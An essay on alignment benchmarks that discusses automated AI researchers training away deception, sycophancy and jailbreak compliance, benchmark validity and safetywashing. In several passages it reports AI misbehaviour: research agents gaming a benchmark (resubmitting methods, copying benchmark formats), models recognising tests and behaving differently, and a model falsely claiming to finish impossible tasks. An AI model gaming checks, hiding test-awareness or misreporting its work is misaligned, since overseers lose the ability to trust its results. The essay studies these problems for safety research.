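Wissner-Gross, who argued in Edge that breakthroughs are limited more by data than by methods, also suggested that making datasets friendly might be simpler than making algorithms friendly. He gave the idea one sentence and no evidence, but some evidence for it now exists.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each kind of misbehaviour. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

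Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across benchmarks, which falls sharply if a method neglects one benchmark. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on test questions. They also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

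According to Anthropic, where the work took place, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Most of the methods were familiar, which fits Wissner-Gross's view. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on published work. For power seeking, 95% used some form of preference optimisation, as Kirk's team did for PRISM-X.

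Training data doesn't seem to have been scarce either. Larger training sets did not raise the scores, and 74% of the methods drew on text that the model had written itself. In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. With about 2,400 training examples it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. (This flatters the agent, because it was optimising the same audit that judged the result, and the early version had already had some alignment training.)

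Researchers already had usable methods for these ten failures and could make their own examples. ImageNet provided both training pictures and a contest, but an equivalent for alignment would mostly have to provide the contest.

### How much measurability explains

Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because public benchmarks for them existed. They write that without benchmarks the agents would have no target to optimise for. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

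Measurability can't be the whole explanation, because the benchmarks were available to people too. Chen's team also asked 28 researchers, each with a paper on one of the failures, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. For deception, the six human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents closed 85%. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The people had one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and partly due to luck.

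The more likely explanation is that results could be measured and attempts were cheap to repeat. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the researchers. Cheap attempts are of little use without a way to tell the good from the bad, and here the benchmarks provided one. This is an inference, because the study had no comparison group of failures without benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues themselves became more cautious about the measure. In their first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They later dropped "objective" and limited the title to well-characterised failures. That seems right to me, because people decide what a benchmark measures, and a language model grades some of these benchmarks.

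### Plenty of benchmarks, little agreement

People who wanted more alignment benchmarks have largely got them. *Race to the Top*, an essay written when safety benchmarks were rare, argued that they would show which lines of work were productive and give researchers, particularly in China, a career reason to work on safety. It expected too few good ones to appear unaided, and recommended workshops, prizes and independent institutions to maintain them. *Making progress bars for Alignment*, a hackathon announcement, attributed the shortage to how few people had tried to make them. Benchmarks can outlast the methods tested on them. Researchers still use ImageNet's pictures long after better networks replaced AlexNet.

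By 2026 there were many safety benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. They applied two checks from social science, which are that tests of the same concept should rank models in a similar order (*convergent validity*) and that tests of different concepts should agree less (*discriminant validity*). Safety benchmarks often failed the first check because tests that supposedly measure the same thing agreed only weakly.

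Rankings of models by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests, so BBQ may be measuring reasoning. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar trouble with tests of *agents*, models that act through software tools. One benchmark, R-Judge, shows a model records of an agent's actions and asks whether they were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

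$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}=\frac{2\times0.527}{1.527}=0.69$$

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored as the safest of 18 models, yet it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing from failing, so a model that tries to do harm and fails also scores as safe.

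Tests of different behaviours can disagree without being faulty, as Wang and colleagues point out. Alignment doesn't need a single score, and the August study used separate benchmarks for each failure. But in a contest on deception, the deception tests must agree, or people must at least understand why they don't. CASP could settle such disagreements with a physical measurement.

### Safety scores that follow capability

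A more basic complaint is that many safety benchmarks measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on 26 chat models. They combined the models' results on a dozen capability tests into one score, using the direction along which the models differed most, and then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking followed it. These are some of their results, with every benchmark oriented so that higher means safer:

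| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting disguised requests | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
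| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the benchmarks in the first three rows look like more capability tests. Ren and colleagues estimate that around half of safety benchmarks are like this. A company can raise its score on them by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*.

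The other half of the benchmarks are a partial answer. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge, so scaling up alone couldn't improve those scores. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, also reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality.

Sometimes a change of formula removes the problem. *Calibration* is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a common measure of it, the Brier score, is in simplified form the sum of two terms:

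$$\text{Brier}=(\text{accuracy}-\text{confidence})^2+\text{accuracy}\,(1-\text{accuracy})$$

The Brier score is the sum of two terms, and lower is better. The first term measures calibration, and the second rewards accuracy. A model that is 50% confident and right half the time scores 0 + 0.25, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09, though both are perfectly calibrated. In Ren's data, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

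Researchers can also test one model before and after training, as Chen and colleagues did, so that differences in capability between models can't explain the result. Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules last once a benchmark becomes popular, and the example of BBQ supports their doubt. Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that one part of BBQ mostly tracked capability, but Desai's team still found its accuracy score in model releases two years later.

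Correlations based on only a few models can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between general knowledge and R-Judge's specificity, the share of harmless records that a model judges harmless. It was 0.85 with nine models and 0.16 with 20.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if something in the text suggests a test, whereas a protein folds the same way whether or not anyone is about to measure it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which the model under test might see. If training teaches a model to spot tests, its scores may improve while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

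Researchers can try to measure whether a method has the side effect of making a model better at recognising tests. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more aware of being evaluated. They also propose generating new tests from records of newly discovered failures and aiming to make those tests realistic. These measures reduce the problem, but a model that recognises a test without showing it would get past them.

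The agents that do the research can game a benchmark too. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the August study's 1,601 attempts. Most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but ten had made training data that copied a benchmark's format. That is a low rate, and none of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen's team notes that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

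### Systems beyond human judgement

The objection that worries me most is that nobody has the right answers to some questions, including the one that matters, which is whether a powerful system would do serious harm once people rely on it. Nobody can safely deploy such a system to find out. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers must therefore use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply. They call this a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of the result is systematically flawed.

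Adding more tests helps less when they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three will pass it 0.8% of the time. If all three rest on the same mistaken assumption, they will pass it 20% of the time, so a safety assessment that assumes independence understates the risk 25-fold. These percentages are invented, but Bowkis's team emphasises the problem. Physicists could correct mistakes like this by running more experiments, but in alignment the experiment that reveals the mistake might itself cause the catastrophe.

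Researchers can create right answers in two ways. One is to build the answer into the test. For example, if a coding task is impossible, any claim to have finished it is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-5.5 made such claims in 29% of samples. The hackathon's organisers similarly asked teams to build models that demonstrably lack the values a safety benchmark tests for but still score well on it, which would reveal a fault in the benchmark.

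The other way is to put a weak model in the position of a human supervisor. Researchers take a task with known answers, hide them, and train a strong model on a weak model's imperfect labels. They then measure how much of the difference in ability the strong model recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{strong model, weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model, true labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

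Suppose a weak model is 60% accurate, and a strong model is 80% accurate when trained on true labels and 72% accurate when trained on the weak model's labels. Training on the weak labels has then recovered 60% of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers on this problem. The agents could work on it because somebody had turned part of a fuzzy question into a measurable one. It is still uncertain whether the mistakes a weak model makes in judging a strong one resemble those a person would make in judging a system far more capable than any today.

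### Who would pay, and who could look

For alignment, the obvious equivalent of Hansard or the web's text is the record of what AI systems do in ordinary use. AI companies already pay to run these systems and can log their behaviour, but the logs contain users' private conversations and behaviour that would embarrass the companies. Alignment therefore comes close to meeting the third condition but not the fourth. Companies are not required to deposit records of their models' failures under any rule like the one that helped to fill the Protein Data Bank.

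Some people in the field have proposed new datasets instead. One idea is to write scenarios in which an AI system has superhuman abilities, describe several things it might do, and have people rank them, perhaps as a game. But the writers would be imagining such a system, and their scenarios may differ from real ones in the ways that matter. Another idea is to record alignment research itself, including document histories, screen recordings and meetings, so that future models can learn how researchers work. Document histories already exist as a by-product of the work, but constant recording would be intrusive.

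The August study weakens the case for recording researchers, at least where failures are measurable. Agents that started from a human expert's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Published research did seem to help. Without the literature review, agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%, though each figure comes from a single run.

Open access also creates a difficulty that the Protein Data Bank didn't have. If a safety test is public, its questions can end up in training data, as GPT-3's developers found with their benchmarks. CASP avoids this by using new proteins. A contest for alignment would need new cases too, and deployment could provide them. Researchers could use their tests to predict how often a new model will deceive its users, then compare the predictions with the company's logs some months later. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar,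 a model trained to forecast the failures of one generation of AI systems from what people knew about the previous one. This would work for common failures, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Resources that also speed up capabilities

A resource good enough to be decisive for alignment might also make AI systems more capable. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is an example. It was built for experiments on how people could supervise systems that know more than they do, but Ren and colleagues found a 77.7% correlation between GPQA scores and general capability, and Wang's team used it simply as a capability test. Research records carry the same risk, because a model that learns to do alignment research could probably do other AI research too.

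The risk varies a good deal between resources. A benchmark for sycophancy or jailbreaks does little to help developers make a model more capable, and a low or negative correlation with capability is some evidence of this before anyone spends much on the benchmark. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report that correlation. General-purpose resources such as open-weight models will unavoidably advance capabilities too, so it makes sense to ask whether they help alignment more than a narrower tool would.

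### The case for a missing theory

Some people would reject the idea of an alignment ImageNet because they think the field doesn't yet understand what to measure, and that more data won't change this. *Position*, Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez's 2026 argument for putting ideas at the centre of machine learning, makes a related complaint, though not about alignment. He thinks a single benchmark score hides why a method works, and wants researchers to start from an idea, work out what it predicts about real models, and design an experiment to check. For example, theorists showed that in simple models, training keeps widening the margin between two categories after the model has stopped making mistakes. Other researchers then looked for this in image networks and found it.

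Ren and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research. For most of the areas they tested, they gave plausible verbal arguments on both sides, then showed that these arguments predicted poorly which benchmarks track capability. This is good evidence against settling such questions by argument alone. It doesn't show that a theory with testable predictions would be useless, and they accept that speculation can help identify new dangers.

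The history of protein structure supports both sides. AlphaFold succeeded without a full theory of how a protein moves as it folds. But it depended on an older result, for which Christian Anfinsen shared a Nobel Prize in 1972. He had shown that a small protein can refold by itself after being unfolded, so its chain of amino acids determines its shape. Without that result, there would have been little reason to expect that the shape could be predicted from the chain alone. Alignment has no comparable result that establishes which observations of a model today determine what a more capable one will do.

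### Whom to recruit

Which outsiders to recruit depends on what is missing. Survey methodologists and psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, can help when people agree that a failure matters but their tests for it give conflicting results. In 1959, social scientists described the checks that Desai's team used. These specialists look like the easiest outsiders to justify recruiting now, because the fault is known and the expertise exists.

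People who could build archives are worth seeking in fields where failures happen but the records are private or scattered. Like the Protein Data Bank, they would mainly need to agree on a format, protect what must stay private, and persuade journals, funders or governments to require deposits. Collecting text would be a smaller part of the job.

Chip engineers can help where two parties agree on what to check but one of them won't reveal the evidence, as with inspections of data centres. Faster chips seem less urgent, since each attempt in the August study took half an hour on one GPU. That could change if the important failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each test would then be long and expensive.

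If nobody can say what a right answer would look like, more data and chips won't help, and the people to look for are theorists, who need not come from AI. Statisticians, for instance, might work on how to combine tests that share assumptions, or on when behaviour in easy cases predicts behaviour in hard ones. It is reasonable to hold theorists to Diaz-Rodriguez's standard that a theory should predict something another researcher can look for in an existing model.
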